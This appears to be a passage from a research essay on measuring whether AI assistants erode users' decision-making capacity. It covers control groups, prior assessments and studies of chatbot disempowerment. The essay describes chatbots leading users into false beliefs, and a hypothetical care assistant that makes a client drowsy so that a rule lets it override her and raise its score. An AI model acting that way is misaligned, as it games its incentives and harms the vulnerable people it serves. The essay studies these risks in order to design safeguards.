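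The comparison works only if the pupils who started using AI would have changed in the same way as the rest without it. Suppose a pupil's score falls from 70 to 56 after he starts, while his classmates' scores fall from 70 to 68. The estimated effect of AI is then a loss of 12 points. But if he turned to AI because he was losing interest in school, and that loss of interest would have lowered his score by a further 5 points anyway, the true effect is a loss of 7 points.

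*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studies one commercial learning platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares supervised with unsupervised work, and problems that are easy to hand to an AI with problems that are not. It concludes that AI reduced both study time and learning. Supervised work is a sensible proxy for work without AI, although a pupil supervised at school may have used AI at home the night before.

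Evidence about skills that people already had is weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and others of doctors at several centres who looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When the doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall is worrying, but the only baseline was the doctors' own past performance, so a change in their patients or workload could account for some or all of it.

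Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were less able to do audit tasks than others with similar experience. They also cite an experiment in which students wrote worse feedback on each other's work after losing an AI tool than they had while using it. This shows that the students relied on the tool, but they might have written equally poor feedback if they had never used it.

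### Conversations with no comparison group

The largest body of evidence about deployed systems comes from people's conversations with them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations. A stronger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the conversation might give the user false beliefs, that the user might leave moral judgments to the AI, and that the user might let it make decisions that ought to express their own values.

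The most common severe danger, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, or about 300,000 a day by the same estimate. Moderate or severe dangers appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

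The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, the user had acted on the AI's words, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted, and often regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

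The ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that a model that wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would produce about two-thirds of the reported cases of severe risk of false beliefs.

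Sharma and colleagues' vulnerability scale comes closer to decision-making capacity than anything the trials measured, since its top level describes a user with "severely compromised capacity". But a language model's rating of one conversation isn't an assessment of whether someone can make a particular decision. The user's vulnerability may also have had nothing to do with the AI. The researchers could not track users across conversations, so they could not tell whether people became more vulnerable as they used the AI. They also distinguish disempowerment from lost ability. For example, someone may be able to write her own comment on a planning proposal but still let an AI submit one that misrepresents her.

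The trend data came from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe dangers rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation. But users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes and so drawn fewer complaints, which would raise the share of dangerous conversations in the sample even if they had not become more common.

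Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe dangers. Approval was also above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't fit their values. A client's satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether her assistant has improved or weakened her ability to judge for herself. Training on it could also be dangerous. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind used to score replies in training, selecting the replies it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering answers were.

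One can also judge the AI's behaviour without measuring its effect on anyone. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes a test in which clinicians and trainees examined 42,230 replies by five language models to material from real counselling conversations. The replies became more directive and included fewer open questions as the conversations went on. A regulator could use such a test to find assistants that are likely to encourage dependence, but the test wouldn't establish whether a particular client had become dependent.

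### Why there may be no clean baseline

All these studies rely on a comparison group that the AI has not influenced, and such groups are becoming harder to find. People who avoid AI differ from those who use it in age, health, money and trust in technology, and researchers can correct only for the differences they have measured.

People who don't use AI can also be affected by other people's use of it. A woman without an assistant may have a daughter who asks a chatbot about her mother's care and a bank that uses one to answer the phone. Random assignment doesn't remove this influence. Twitter kept a random group of accounts off its personalised timeline for years, but the people in that group still read and replied to posts by people who had it. If AI changes how everyone around the woman behaves, comparing her with a neighbour who has an assistant misses the effects they share.

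When a researcher removes one AI, participants may use another. Shen and Tamkin had this problem within a single hour. In one of their pilot studies, 35 per cent of the developers in the group without AI used it anyway, and in the next, about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings. They had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. If a quarter of a comparison group secretly uses AI as heavily as the AI group does, a true gap of 20 points between the groups appears as 15.

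For the baseline-capacity rule, substitution causes a worse problem than diluted measurement. In the model of slow dependence, the woman's capacity falls to 58 in year 6, just below the threshold. Suppose that without this assistant she would have bought a rival one that took over just as many of her decisions, so her capacity would still have fallen to 58. Read literally, the rule then lets her assistant override her, because she would have lacked capacity even if this particular AI had never acted. The rival could override its own clients on the same grounds.

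To prevent this, the designer has to leave every such assistant out of the baseline, not only the one that needs permission. That seems right, but it makes the baseline harder to measure, because fewer and fewer people live without any AI and the records from before AI are getting older.

Some people will never have lived as adults without AI. A pupil who was 12 when the Chinese study began in 2022 will turn 78 in 2088. Any records of her from before she used AI will describe a child. It is unclear what it would mean to ask how she would decide if she had never used it, since she would have had a different education and perhaps a different career. For her generation, a written standard of ordinary care may be the only workable baseline.

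The baseline is also hard to measure because it depends on what people would do instead of using the AI system. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces. He describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to the stranger, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube, but it might look harmful compared with a close friend.

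Capacity presumably depends in the same way on what the person would have done instead. Without her assistant, the 82-year-old with mild memory loss might have discussed the move with her daughter, searched the web or talked to nobody. She might have had capacity if she had talked to her daughter, but lacked it if she had talked to nobody. Tappin adds that widespread use changes the alternatives, since the friend she would once have called may now be using a chatbot too.

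Tappin thinks a chatbot's effect on society should be measured against what people would actually have been doing otherwise. That comparison is less suitable for deciding whether a person's decision may be overridden. If AI assistants have led a woman's friends to stop visiting, as the nurse did in the earlier example, her isolation would be part of the baseline and would count in the AI's favour.

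Tappin notes that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that lead someone to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm is likely. He finds nothing in the Act or its guidelines that defines "otherwise". It could mean without AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with other sources of information. A court that has to choose between these meanings will face much the same problem as an assessor of baseline capacity.

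### Control groups

The most direct remedy is for the operator of a care assistant to introduce it to clients in random order, so that everyone eventually gets it and those still waiting form a comparison group. If 80 per cent of people would have capacity without the assistant and 70 per cent have capacity with it, a trial needs about 290 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. For a fall from 80 to 78 per cent, it needs about 6,500 in each group. Harm to a small minority of clients could therefore go undetected in all but the largest trials.

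If harm takes two years to appear, as it did in the entrance exams, some clients have to wait at least that long for the assistant, including people it would have helped to decide for themselves. They may also behave differently because they know they are waiting. Tappin mentions this criticism of a therapy chatbot trial, since evidence suggests that being on a waiting list can make patients worse. Once the last client has the assistant, there is no comparison group left. A company could keep a permanent group without it, but would have to justify withholding a service it believes to be useful, and many people in that group would probably find another AI.

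### Regular assessments without the AI

An assessor could instead test every client at fixed intervals with the assistant switched off. This would give information about individuals without depriving anyone of the service for long. In the model of slow dependence, the woman would score 86 after two years, whereas ageing alone would have left her at 96. An assessor who noticed the decline could have the assistant hand some decisions back to her while she was still far above the threshold, without determining exactly what she would have scored without the assistant's influence.

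A client who already depends on her assistant does worse at first without it than if she had never had it, so testing her without it can understate her baseline. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether information was true before, during and after help from a chatbot, over four weeks. Their unaided accuracy right after the help fell from week to week, more steeply than their accuracy before it. An assessor should therefore not test a client at the end of a morning spent with her assistant, and the assistant should not choose the appointment time.

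Repeated testing changes what it measures, because a person tested without their AI assistant twice a year gets some practice at managing alone and may also learn the questions. The practice is welcome, but learned answers could hide a decline. Testing without the assistant also conflicts with the law, which requires capacity to be judged with all practicable help. A poor result can be a reason to investigate the assistant's influence, but it should never be enough by itself to show that the person lacks capacity.

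### Records made before adoption

An independent assessment before a client starts using an assistant takes a few hours and can greatly improve a later estimate. Suppose all the clients in the invented trial had taken such an assessment, and the researchers had divided them into a stronger and a weaker half.

| Half, by first assessment | Have capacity without AI | Have capacity with AI | Chance that someone who lacks capacity with the AI would have had it without |
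|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 98% | 88% | 83% to 100% |
| Weaker | 62% | 52% | 21% to 100% |

The averages are still 80 and 70 per cent, but the rule can now use the record to protect people in the stronger half. If one of them lacks capacity after five years with the assistant, the assistant is very probably responsible, and the rule should forbid it to override her. For someone in the weaker half, the record makes it only slightly clearer whether the assistant is responsible.

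Such records become less useful as they get older, because a stroke or a bereavement can change someone more than an assistant would. They also contain sensitive information about people whose capacity nobody has yet doubted, so many clients may reasonably refuse to be assessed. Someone independent of the operator should keep the records. No such records exist for people who already depend on an assistant or who have used AI since childhood.

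### Ranges instead of a single estimate

When the evidence allows several answers, an assessor can report all of them, and the rule can then set out what to do. In the invented trial, both ranges extend to 100 per cent, so a rule that forbade an override whenever the person might have been capable would forbid every override. Narrowing the ranges requires a further assumption.

Suppose independent experts agree that the assistant gave capacity to at most 5 per cent of the people in each half. It then took capacity away from 10 to 15 per cent of the people in the weaker half, where 48 per cent now lack it. Someone in that half who lacks capacity therefore has a 21 to 31 per cent chance of having been capable without the assistant. If the rule requires only that she would probably have lacked capacity anyway, the assistant may override her. In the stronger half, the chance is still at least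 83 per cent, so the assistant may not override someone who lacks capacity.

The result depends heavily on the experts' assumption. If the assistant helped fewer people, it must also have harmed fewer to produce the same average, so its operator would benefit from arguing that it had hardly improved anyone's capacity. Even if the experts are right, between a fifth and a third of the people overridden in the weaker half would have been capable without the AI.

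Group estimates also bring back part of the original incentive. A woman in the weaker half may still have capacity and refuse to move into care. If the assistant makes her drowsy, the estimate based on the old trial figures is that she would probably have lacked capacity anyway, so the rule lets the assistant override her. It then scores 9 instead of 4, as it would under the current-capacity rule. The assistant's action doesn't change the trial figures, so the estimate can't show what it did.

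A recent individual assessment would close most of this gap. If an independent assessor found the woman capable in March and the assistant reports in April that she isn't, the assistant should have no authority over her until somebody has looked for the cause, regardless of her group's averages. This requires frequent assessments and people to investigate sudden changes. Both would be most expensive for frail clients, whose capacity often changes for reasons unrelated to AI.
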